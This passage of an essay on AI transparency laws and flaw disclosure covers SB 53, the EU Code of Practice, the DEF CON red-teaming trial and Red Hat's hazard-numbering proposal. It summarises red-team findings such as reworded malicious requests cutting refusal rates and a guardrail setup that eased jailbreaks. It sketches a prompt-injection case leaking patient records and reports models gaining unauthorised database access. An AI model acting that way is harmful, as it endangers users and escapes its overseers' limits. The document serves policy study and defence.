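Gao (2026) adds in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that the AI Office can demand documents and order a company to correct its practices. Downstream developers can also file a complaint if a model maker gives them inadequate documentation.

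Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that the rules become enforceable for existing models only in August 2027. The models that buyers could choose for Kumma therefore have different deadlines. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so it has until August 2027, while GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and has to comply now.

The Commission may not have enough people to use its powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Under the Code, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,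 but a regulator still depends on the company to notice and report the incident.

| | SB 53 transparency report | EU model documentation | EU Safety and Security Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; risk summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million | A general-purpose model on the EU market, with an exemption for some open-source models | A model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
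| Hazards covered | Catastrophic risks from weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, and loss of control | No list of hazards; mainly technical facts, limits and uses | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and other large-scale risks |
| Recipient | The public | Downstream developers; regulators on request | The AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public |
| Timing | By release | By release on the EU market | By release on the EU market, with a short delay in some cases |
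| Updating | New report for a substantially modified model | Developer keeps it current | When the case for safety weakens, and at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. That is true of what companies have to examine, but the public may still learn more from California's law, because it requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk results for every new frontier model. In the EU, only the AI Office can read the full Model Report.

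### Carnegie's study and the case against these laws

In *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) looked at SB 53 a year after it passed. They found that previously hypothetical dangers were now documented, such as models exploiting unknown software weaknesses and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. In their view, the law is mainly valuable as a source of evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, the government checks these disclosures, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

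The study calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and argues that California must do more to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much of the study is advice on questions the state hasn't settled, such as how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. Its writers are well informed but not all disinterested, as one has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services. The study makes a good case for collecting evidence, but it doesn't measure whether SB 53 has prevented any harm.

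Some critics of SB 53 think it asks for too little, while others think it asks for too much and usually complain about cost. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and a company may have to work out how each state defines a frontier developer. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives the example of a Michigan bill that covers any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model, regardless of computing power.

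Reason Foundation suggests that states could align their definitions, perhaps with SB 53 as the model. California's report alone is a light burden because a company can reuse its system card. Writing down a release date and a list of intended uses is also a small expense for a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations.

Both laws deal sensibly with details that could help an attacker. California lets companies redact them, and the EU has companies send them to a regulator. The EU's method is better for catching a misleading report, because someone outside the company routinely reads the full version. Under SB 53, the unredacted version can stay in the company's files for five years without anyone asking for it.

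I find that gap harder to excuse than the cost.

A company can comply fully with SB 53 and still publish little of substance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

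SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, and a materially misleading statement can now cost a company money. These protections help most when a company lies or breaks a clear promise, and much less when the promise is vague. Punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, warns that many of them are quietly retreating from their commitments, according to KQED. Regular outside audits, which Wiener's first bill included, would be a more direct remedy.

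### Hazards that neither regime covers

Both laws use thresholds of training compute to decide which models need the closest attention. Developers can measure compute easily and estimate it before training begins, but it is a rough guide to danger. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the safety disclosures in both laws apply mainly to models above the thresholds, which leaves out many of the open-weight models that people download and modify.

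Suppose a start-up trains a chatbot model with 10²⁴ operations, and the model sometimes tells people to stop taking their heart medicine. SB 53 wouldn't apply, because the training compute is a hundredth of the law's threshold. In the EU, the start-up would have to document the model's size and intended uses, but it wouldn't have to send the AI Office a Model Report. If it released the model under a qualifying open-source licence, it wouldn't need the documentation.

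A larger model wouldn't necessarily change the result in California. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so bad medical advice that killed 1,000 people in 1,000 separate conversations would not be a catastrophic risk. The EU's broader idea of systemic risk could cover harm to public health on that scale, but probably not a failure that affects a few users.

The same gap affects hazards that companies have already disclosed. Neither SB 53 nor the Code of Practice required Anthropic to publish how often Opus 5.5 gave harmful answers about eating disorders. They also did not require OpenAI to reveal that its child-safety classifier missed more images of Black children, because a classifier with one task is not a general-purpose model. Both companies could omit such results from their next cards without breaking these rules.

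Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, which could include some AI toys, will apply from August 2028. For now, a parent or tester who finds that a talking bear gives dangerous advice can't use California's incident channel, which is for critical safety incidents. They can complain to the toymaker or to OpenAI, but neither SB 53 nor the Code requires either company to record the complaint where future buyers would see it.

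## Using the card to judge reported flaws, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

A company that wanted to record such complaints for future buyers would first have to decide which ones describe a real fault. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose counting an outside report as a flaw if the model's behaviour violates the promises in its card.

The proposal adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which security researchers and software companies have practised for about thirty years. A researcher who finds a weakness tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before telling the public. Following this routine also protects researchers by showing good faith if a company threatens legal action.

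### Why the rules for software don't transfer

Under the rules for software, a weakness is either there or not. If an email program lets a stranger read your messages, one demonstration proves it. But everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam. Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of one missed email is of little use to the filter's maker, and even thousands of missed emails may require only more training data. A report that describes an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more valuable.

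Counting failures one at a time also becomes impractical for a popular model. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) describes a language model that correctly refuses 99% of the requests that would lead to a toxic answer. With enough users, it will still produce billions of toxic answers. If each one counted as a vulnerability, the company might have to report them all separately, even if they had the same cause.

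Some serious faults don't fit the definition of a vulnerability. An image generator that draws nearly every doctor as a man doesn't damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anything. The CVE system has little precedent even for security products. A weakness in Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE number, although an attacker would have needed a great many examples to exploit it. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, the coordination centre CERT published a note, but the weakness received no CVE number.

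Fixes are harder to confirm too. Most consumer models run on the maker's computers, and users usually can't see when the maker changes the version. If a flaw stops appearing, the reporter can't tell whether the maker fixed it or the model happened to answer differently.

### What the card has to promise

The card can work as a standard only if outsiders can test its claims, so Cattell and colleagues want the intent section to contain a mission statement and as many exact performance measures as possible. The scope section lists known problems that the maker will not or cannot fix within the next year. They give examples for a malware detector and for models that work with images.

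| Part of the card | Malware detector | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: mission statement | Sorts Windows programs into malicious and harmless, and counts adware as malicious | Produces images that are safe for work, safe for children and free of demographic bias |
| Intent: performance measures | A false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 on each customer's data, if the customer has over 100 devices | Shows people in particular careers at the demographic rates of the United States |
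| Scope | Packing a program (compressing or disguising its code) is a known way to defeat the detector, and the maker has no plans to fix this | Small deliberate changes to an image can fool the model, so nobody should use it for sensitive purposes |

The malware detector's maker promises certain error rates on each customer's own files, so a customer can check whether the detector meets them. An error rate in the 2019 model card described how a model had performed on one test.

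If a card calls a generator's images "safe for children", a single explicit picture breaks that promise, and Cattell and colleagues accept that certain failures are intolerable even once. A better-written card would state a margin of error for its promise about careers. Without one, even a tiny mismatch with American demographics would break that promise under an equally strict reading, though Cattell and colleagues suggest that a mismatch within industry standards might not be officially recognized as a flaw.

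The card also has to describe the whole system. A language model's card may warn that the model can produce hate speech, while the card for a chatbot built on it says that a filter blocks hate speech. Hate speech that gets past the filter is then a flaw in the chatbot but not in the model. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which had an extensive card, with an early Mistral model, which was meant for other developers to build on and had a sparse one. Someone reporting a flaw in the Mistral model would have found very little in its card to hold the company to.

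### How a report becomes a numbered flaw

A report goes through up to six steps:

1. The reporter submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have given, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. One sample is enough to submit.
2. The maker checks that the samples support the report. This is called triage.
3. The maker reviews whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the intent. It can also ask for more data, or reject the report because the statistics are poor.
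4. If the maker rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.
5. An accepted flaw receives a Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE) number, modelled on CVE numbers. Red Hat later built on this idea.
6. A computer stores the samples and periodically tries them again, because a fault that disappears in one version can return in the next.

The appeal panel is the biggest departure from software practice, where makers often assign the identifying numbers for vulnerabilities in their own products. Cattell and colleagues argue that a maker should not have the only say over a report, especially when nobody else can verify the problem. If the maker says its internal records disprove a report but would reveal customers' secrets, the panel can read the records and decide without showing them to the reporter. Cattell and colleagues expect most reports to be settled without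 the panel, and suggest that the outside experts in planned AI audits could also serve on it.

The repeated checks could make a flaw look fixed when it isn't. Cattell and colleagues want makers to add reported samples to their training data as well as their tests, but a model trained on those exact samples may get them right and still fail on similar ones. The maker could avoid this by keeping some of the samples out of training.

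### Eight false alarms in 2,000 files

The malware detector's promise can show how a reviewer would judge a report. The results below are invented for illustration.

A company with 150 computers suspects that the detector blocks too many harmless programs. An employee runs the detector on 2,000 files picked at random from all the harmless files on its computers. The detector wrongly flags 8 of them, compared with the 2 or so expected at the promised false positive rate of 0.001.

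Bad luck probably doesn't explain this result. If the detector's false-alarm rate matched the stated rate, the chance of 8 or more false alarms in 2,000 files would be about 1 in 900, so the employee has good evidence that the true rate is higher. Four false alarms would have been much weaker evidence, even though that is twice the expected number, because the chance of 4 or more at the stated rate is about 1 in 7.

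Suppose instead that the employee picks the files by hand. They scan 100,000 harmless files, and the detector wrongly flags 100, as promised. The employee submits 8 of those 100 files together with 1,992 that the detector passed. The report again shows 8 false alarms in 2,000 files. This doesn't show that the false alarm rate is higher than promised, because the 0.1% calculation works only if the files were chosen at random.

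A maker can cheat in the same way by answering a fair report with a test on unusually easy files. AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the hacking conference DEF CON, warned that "lying with statistics is possible on both sides". So the panel would need to know how each side chose its data, and could ask for a new random sample if the two disagreed.

The wording of the promise also matters. The promised rate applies to each customer, so a company whose engineers write unusual software could have a valid complaint even if the detector did well on average across all customers. If the promise covered only the average, the same 8 false alarms would not show a violation.

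### How a maker can define its flaws away

A developer can keep reported problems from counting as flaws by promising very little in its card. If a toymaker's card said that its talking bear was for entertainment and listed unsuitable answers as a known limitation, nothing the bear told a child about sex or matches would count as a flaw.

Companies already exclude many AI failures from the programmes through which outsiders report security problems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI problems. They then counted how often the policies put particular AI problems in or out of scope.

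| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies usually accept reports about threats to customers' data or to their own property, but are much less willing to accept reports about what a model says. Seven companies excluded some problems because the behaviour was expected. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". The same reasoning would also rule out a flaw report, since a flaw has to be unexpected.

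Some of the exclusions are reasonable. These policies cover security reports, for which many companies pay rewards, and a company may handle other complaints elsewhere. Google sends some reports of abuse to a separate channel, and argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. But when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents, most of the incidents concerned the safety of a model's content, the kind of problem that companies are most likely to exclude.

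Cattell and colleagues partly answer this with a "common use" clause for general-purpose models. If enough people use a model for something its card doesn't mention, the maker would have to add that use to the card and accept reports about it. The maker would look for such uses every three or six months. Eventually, an independent body could keep a shared, numbered list of common uses so that different makers' cards refer to them the same way.

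The clause would help with a chatbot whose card doesn't mention medical advice even though a tenth of its users ask for it. But Cattell and colleagues don't set the threshold, which they write as "X% of users or Y number of deployments". The choice matters because a use by 4 million of a chatbot's 500 million users would fall short of a 1% threshold.

The result also depends on how someone groups the uses. Health questions as a whole might easily pass the threshold, while questions about medicine doses for babies might not. If a chatbot runs on its maker's computers, the maker has the records needed to count its uses, but there may be no one who can count the uses of an open-weight model, which people run on their own computers.

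Rare but dangerous uses are the hardest to judge. When a report concerns a use the card doesn't cover, the panel first decides whether the use is common, and assesses the harm only if it is. Talking toys are probably a tiny share of what people do with OpenAI's models, so the panel might never assess the harm described in a report about Kumma. I think the panel should consider frequency and harm together, with a lower threshold for uses that could injure someone.

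Adding a use to the card doesn't establish how well the model must perform at it. If the card lists medical advice as a use but gives no maximum error rate, a reporter who finds mistakes in 3% of answers still can't show that 3% is too many.

### The trial at DEF CON

The proposal had a large public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON in Las Vegas. AI Village invited attendees to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A second Ai2 model, WildGuard, acted as a guardrail. Staff from Ai2 and the Digital Safety Research Institute took the maker's role and judged the reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part, prepared 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

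The organisers wrote a new card for the event because OLMo's existing documentation listed test scores but not the model's intended use. They left out many details and included some claims the model could not meet, so that participants would have many flaws to find. One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

Using AI Village's *Rubric*, the judges considered whether a report showed a violation that warranted changing the card or the model, whether a published test already covered the behaviour, and whether the reporter had collected the data soundly. A report that contradicted a published test needed stronger evidence than one about untested behaviour.

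Most participants were used to hunting for software vulnerabilities, where one success is enough, and many submitted a single prompt that had produced a bad answer. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that a single example is weak evidence because a tester needs only about 100 tries, on average, to find a failure in a system that behaves properly 99% of the time.

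After half a day, the organisers changed the rewards to $500 for a report that showed the card needed changing and $50 for a single prompt that produced a violation. The judges went back through the earlier reports and paid more than 20 of the $50 rewards, mostly for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks were so easy to produce that the organisers then stopped paying $50 for them. McGregor and colleagues give no total for the reports accepted during the event.

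In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Dustin Farley, who was new to testing language models, describes how the judges taught him to write a better report. They asked him to quote the part of the card he disputed and to compare its failure rate with the one he had observed. He then ran 20 prompts 25 times each, and later found that he needed about 100 different prompts to make a solid case. One of his reports led the judges to add that certain changes to the wording of malicious requests could lower the refusal rate from a nominal 90% to 66–72%, which means the model would comply about three times as often.

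The best single report came from Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he describes realising that he should attack the card more than the model. The card attributed broad abilities to OLMo and did not mention legal advice. He asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, and it confidently described them. The judges wanted at least 20 different prompts, so he added 12 to his original eight. The judges then amended the card to warn that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

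### What the trial taught about cards

Shea-Blymyer's report improved the card but did not change the model, which could still invent laws. The new warning also narrowed the scope, so the next person to report an invented law would have found it harder to show a flaw. The process can therefore lead to the same narrow scope that a maker could have written from the start, although here someone at least had to demonstrate the danger first, and readers learned about it.

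McGregor and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that the warning makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat two earlier incidents in which lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented. That is plausible for people who read the card, but the trial did not measure how many users read it or whether they act on it.

The episode led McGregor and colleagues to compare two ways of writing a scope. Makers of language models usually claim general abilities and then rule out uses that prove unsafe, as Ai2 did with legal advice. The alternative is to list the uses the maker has evidence for and treat every other use as unsupported. This is safer for buyers, who can see what the maker has tested, but it gives makers the narrow scope that critics of the proposal should worry about. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the best approach is probably a combination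 of the two.

The judges also found a mistake in their own system. They had expected WildGuard to block harmful requests outright, but it was set up to send them back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see the setting. Describing OLMo and WildGuard separately in a card would not have revealed the problem.

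Some of the card's numbers were also unreliable. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, which announces a follow-up event, acknowledges that the organisers had assumed the tests behind the card were accurate, and that faulty tests could give false assurance. If a test wrongly marks harmful answers as refusals, the refusal rate on the card is higher than the model's true rate. The organisers designed the follow-up event to pay people for finding errors in the tests.

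Judging took a lot of expertise. Judges had to work out whether a chemical was illegal and whether an answer was harmful in one culture and acceptable in another. On the second day, they stopped accepting reports in languages other than English because they had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. That was understandable at a weekend event, but a permanent programme with the same rule would miss failures that affect only people who don't speak English. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) notes that the judges had to evaluate every report by hand and that what counts as harm is still deeply subjective.

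Shea-Blymyer raised another statistical problem. Suppose the maker promises in the card that the model will refuse 95% of toxic questions about minorities, and a tester finds that it refuses only 90% of those about left-handed people. Whether the maker should change the card depends partly on how many groups the tester tried. If the model treats 20 groups equally well and the tester checks each one at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one group looks worse purely by luck is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Reporters should therefore list every group they tested, including those where they found no problem. At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and answer, which made it hard to submit only the failures.

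The trial provides much less evidence about the appeal panel. AI Village had promised that independent experts would hear disputes, and Longpre and colleagues later wrote that such a panel mediated them. But McGregor and colleagues describe participants arguing their cases at the judges' table, helped by volunteers who took their side, and record no ruling by an independent panel. Most of McGregor's group worked for the organisations that played the maker, and the group also included Cattell and Ghosh, so an outside account of the disputes would be useful.

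### FLARE-AI and the search for someone to tell

Participants at DEF CON could walk over to the maker's table, but elsewhere people who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) called for companies to accept reports about a broad range of flaws, protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and help build a shared system for passing reports on. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes these proposals as the work of 34 people from fields including machine learning, law and security.

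FLARE-AI, which followed in June 2026, is an attempt to build the shared system. Longpre and colleagues based its design on their comparison of 12 reporting systems and on advice from 49 experts in 32 organisations. The systems' reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms. Many forms also don't ask for details that developers need, such as the model's version and whether the person used it through a website, an API or another company's product.

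FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. It begins with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Someone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities and can't continue, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

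The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several organisations at once. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model involved, and produces the report in a format that their software can read. If a PIRG tester had reported Kumma this way and named GPT-4o, FLARE-AI would have suggested OpenAI and public databases of AI faults as recipients. FoloToy might have been harder to reach, since a small toymaker is less likely to be on the list.

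FLARE-AI also avoids narrow scope when it collects reports, because it defines a flaw so broadly that a tester can report one in a talking bear that has no card. But each recipient decides what to do with the report, and FLARE-AI has no panel to hear an appeal. The two proposals could work together. FLARE-AI would deliver a report, and the panel would use the card to decide whether the report describes a flaw.

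Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advised on the design of FLARE-AI, and some of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports through it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Longpre and colleagues fixed problems such as confusing terms, but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI has no central store of reports, so a buyer can learn about a flaw only if the reporter or a recipient publishes it.

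## Hazard numbers and a hazard status format in Red Hat's 2024 proposal

Red Hat proposed a central public record of AI hazards in November 2024. *Building Trust*, by Sidhpurwala and colleagues, describes a database that gives each confirmed hazard a number, and a format for stating which products the hazard affects. A toymaker choosing a model for a talking bear could look up the model's known hazards, much as a software company can look up the vulnerabilities in a free component.

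### Why hazards get their own process

Red Hat would handle security vulnerabilities in AI models mostly as software companies already do, with CVE numbers and VEX statements. Hazards would go through a parallel process because they differ from vulnerabilities in when they appear, who notices them and who can judge them.

A model's maker has to act quickly once anyone finds a vulnerability, but a hazard can emerge slowly as people's expectations change, even if the model stays the same. For example, an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman might get no complaints at launch but many five years later. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare this kind of hazard to a logic bomb, which is malicious code that lies in a program until something sets it off, except that nobody plants the hazard on purpose.

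Hazards also require different expertise from security problems. Investigating a stolen password takes knowledge of cryptography, networks and access controls, while judging a harmful answer may take knowledge of philosophy or cognitive science. The people with the most relevant experience often work in trust and safety teams at social media companies. *Building Trust* also proposes involving ethicists, policymakers and the general public.

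The two kinds of problem can still occur together. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page that a health chatbot reads, the chatbot might reveal a patient's records and give dangerous advice. Sidhpurwala and colleagues therefore want separate teams within one risk programme, and warn that a company will miss risks if it manages the two in isolation. Reporters often can't tell which kind of problem they have found, so the reporting forms may need enough fields in common for the maker to sort the reports.

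Red Hat applies the distinction between security and safety to its own models. According to its policy page for AI vulnerabilities, Red Hat rates security problems on a four-point scale from low to critical. A flaw that easily exposes other users' data would be critical. Red Hat does not class safety issues as vulnerabilities, so even potentially fatal medical advice from a chatbot would get no rating on this scale.

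### Five fields for the card

Sidhpurwala and colleagues want every model card to contain the same minimum set of fields so that buyers can compare models. They start with the fields from the 2019 model card and add or change five.

| Field | What the maker writes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and use | Who the model is for, what they can use it for and how, with precise claims about how well it works | Check whether a planned use matches, and hold the maker to its claims |
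| Scope | Known problems that the maker will not or cannot fix | Decide which protections to add, and avoid reporting a problem the maker has already excluded |
| Evaluation data | Which safety evaluation framework the maker used, if any, and the results | Compare models that went through the same evaluation |
| Governance | How the maker produced the model and how to contact the people responsible | Find out where to send a report |
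| References (optional) | Links to material such as an AI bill of materials, a safety audit or a security audit | Check the components and look for evidence beyond the card |

Red Hat's 2024 proposal calls for storing the card in a standard format and distributing it with the model. A company's software could then read the card and block a model that lacked, for example, a safety audit.

Red Hat's *AI System Card* (2026) for Ask Red Hat, a chatbot that answers customers' questions about the company's products, uses most of these fields. The intent is to help people find information that is already public. The scope excludes harmless role-playing and answers to off-topic questions, which Red Hat does not plan to fix. The card also warns that the underlying model has had no safety alignment (training to avoid harmful output) and may produce problematic answers to specially crafted prompts.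 A downstream developer considering the same model would learn that it needs guardrails.

The card is weaker on the precise claims that *Building Trust* recommends. It omits how often the chatbot's answers match the documentation and has no evaluation results. The governance field lists one security email address for both kinds of problem, although different experts may read the messages.

### How a hazard gets a number

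The reporter checks the card, then writes to the maker. If the card excludes the use or the problem, the maker will probably close the report as invalid. If the maker accepts the report, the maker asks a central, neutral committee for a CFE number. If the maker refuses, the reporter can take the case to a panel. Once the maker or the panel accepts a hazard, it goes into a public database, and the maker publishes a safety advisory that links to the entry.

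Makers and distributors can also request numbers for hazards they find themselves. This could help with a free model whose original developers no longer work on it, since a company that still distributes it could get the hazard added to the database.

Much of this comes from Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge. They kept its definition of a flaw almost word for word but changed the term to "hazard", so that nobody would confuse a "safety flaw" with a "security flaw". The CFE number, the panel and the sample statements of intent and scope also come from the earlier proposal. The committee that manages the numbers, the separate process for hazards and the status format are new.

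Red Hat left out three safeguards. Cattell and colleagues let a maker exclude only problems it would not or could not fix within the next year, which gives it a reason to review each exclusion. Red Hat's version has no time limit, so a maker could exclude a problem permanently. Red Hat also dropped the common-use clause, which could bring a popular but unlisted use into the card. Finally, *Building Trust* mentions that makers may develop tests to stop a problem from returning, but it does not include a computer that stores the reported samples and retests them, so a buyer who reads that a hazard is fixed would have to trust the maker.

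The committee's members would also staff the panel at first, to give it some expertise. Under the proposal, each body should be neutral "and/or" have good representation from major vendors and reporters, but a representative body isn't necessarily neutral. A panel of vendors' employees would know the subject well, but an outsider in a dispute with a vendor might reasonably want other judges. The workflow also has no deadlines, so a maker could keep a reporter waiting indefinitely by neither accepting nor rejecting the report.

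### HEX, field by field

A CFE number identifies a hazard, but a buyer also needs to know whether it matters in a particular product. For vulnerabilities, VEX statements answer that question. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a Hazards Exposure eXchange, or HEX, to do the same for hazards. They expect most VEX fields to carry over and describe the ones that would change:

- **Identifier:** a unique code for the place where the hazard entered, such as a commit, which marks one saved version of a model or its files. VEX has the ID of a software component here.
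- **Category:** the stage of the model's life in which the hazard arose, such as training, and its source.
- **Status:** affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation. The maker has to take the card's intended use into account when choosing one.
- **Justification:** the reason for the status. The three examples are `model_use_not_approved`, `guardrails_in_place` and `tuned_out`.

HEX should also list which uses of a model a hazard affects, because one model can have many uses. Buyers could then correct decisions they had already based on bad output.

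Suppose a language model tells people who have missed a pill to take two the next time, which is dangerous with some medicines. Its card promises advice that agrees with the official leaflets, so the committee accepts the hazard and issues a number. A pharmacy uses the model in a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A clinic uses the same model to book appointments, with a filter that passes medical questions to a nurse. Their HEX records might look like this, with every detail invented:

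| Field | Pharmacy chatbot | Clinic booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | CFE-EXAMPLE-1, advises a double dose after a missed pill | CFE-EXAMPLE-1, advises a double dose after a missed pill |
| Identifier | Commit a41c | Commit a41c |
| Category | Fine-tuning; errors in the practice conversations | Fine-tuning; errors in the practice conversations |
| Status | Affected | Unaffected |
| Justification | None | `guardrails_in_place` |
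| Effect on this use | Answers about missed doses may be dangerous | The filter sends medical questions to a nurse |

The pharmacy now knows it has to act, and can change its status to "fixed" once it has installed a corrected model. A hospital considering both products can see the difference without testing either.

The clinic's "unaffected" is less certain than the same word in a VEX statement. A software maker can often show that its product never runs the faulty code, but a filter usually catches only some of the questions it should. Suppose patients ask the booking assistant 10,000 questions a month about missed doses, and the filter catches 98% of them, so 200 reach the model. If the model recommends a double dose in 5% of its answers, ten patients a month get dangerous advice from a product listed as "unaffected". HEX would be more useful if makers that relied on a guardrail had to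 report the guardrail's version and measured miss rate.

The justification `model_use_not_approved` could mislead readers in another way. *Building Trust* doesn't define it, but it presumably means that the hazard arises only in a use the maker hasn't approved. OpenAI doesn't recommend its chatbot for children, so it could mark a hazard to small children as not affecting its model. That would be accurate for OpenAI's intended use, but a toy bear running on the model could still explain matches to a four-year-old. FoloToy would need to publish its own record for the bear, and parents would need to find it.

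A model with many modified versions raises a similar problem. If one developer trains a hazard out of its copy, `tuned_out` applies only to that copy, and further training by someone else could bring it back. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want HEX to cover all of a model's variants, which could mean thousands of records for a popular free model.

### Dangers the maker already knew about

Red Hat defines a hazard as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope. This fits the missed-pill case well, because the maker promised advice that agreed with the leaflets and the model gave different advice, which nobody had planned.

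On a strict reading, the word "unexpected" excludes failures that the maker measured before release. For example, Anthropic measured harmful responses about eating disorders in Opus 5.5 before releasing it. It doesn't intend those responses but expects some of them, so they would not count as hazards or get a number, even though they are just as dangerous to users. Dropping "unexpected" and asking only whether the behaviour is outside the intent and scope would solve this, as long as a maker couldn't then move every measured failure into the scope.

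The definition is least suited to dangerous abilities that work as designed, which take up much of a frontier system card. Neither GPT-5's skill in biology nor Opus 5.5's possible ability to help with known weapons would have an entry in the hazard database.

Some dangerous output would be handled through the security process instead. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a loss of confidentiality to include output that could cause widespread damage and isn't generally available on the internet. If the card says the model should not reveal such information and an attacker gets it anyway, the weakness counts as a vulnerability and could receive a CVE number. Vulnerability databases would then record a way past the safeguards, but readers would still need the system card to learn how much harm someone could do by using it.

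There is a fair case for leaving a model's abilities out of the database. The database tracks problems that somebody can fix or avoid, and marking a model's knowledge of biology as "fixed" would make little sense when vaccine researchers rely on it. Capability thresholds suit that kind of danger better. But a buyer who assumed the hazard list was complete could mistake a very capable model with no entries for a safe one.

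Red Hat's reasons for treating hazards separately are also in tension with its definition. If hazards emerge as society changes, a card written at release may not cover them. A broad promise, such as images "free of demographic bias", can still apply because people can use the current meaning of bias, but it is hard to test. A promise of a particular error rate is easy to test but covers only the failures that the maker thought of. Cattell and colleagues ask for both kinds of statement in a card. Red Hat combines them in one field and borrows only the broad example.

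### What Red Hat left unfinished

Sidhpurwala and colleagues present HEX as an idea to explore. They leave the full list of fields and justifications to later research informed by experience with CFE numbers. They list requirements for a taxonomy, meaning an agreed set of hazard categories, but don't choose one. In their view, a good taxonomy needs a licence that lets anyone use it, open development, room for extensions, enough detail for use in tests, and care not to print harmful answers as examples.

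Two other gaps would matter to a buyer. The proposal has no severity score, so an offensive joke and advice to take a lethal dose could look equally serious in the database. It also leaves open who would host and fund the committee.

CVE was also incomplete at first. In a summary of the paper on Red Hat's website, Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare their committee to the 1999 launch of CVE by the American nonprofit MITRE. Cattell and colleagues point out that the standard product names, catalogue of weakness types and severity scores that now accompany CVE numbers became established only in the mid-2000s. A hazard committee could likewise have started with only numbers and short descriptions.

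### Who has taken up CFE numbers and HEX

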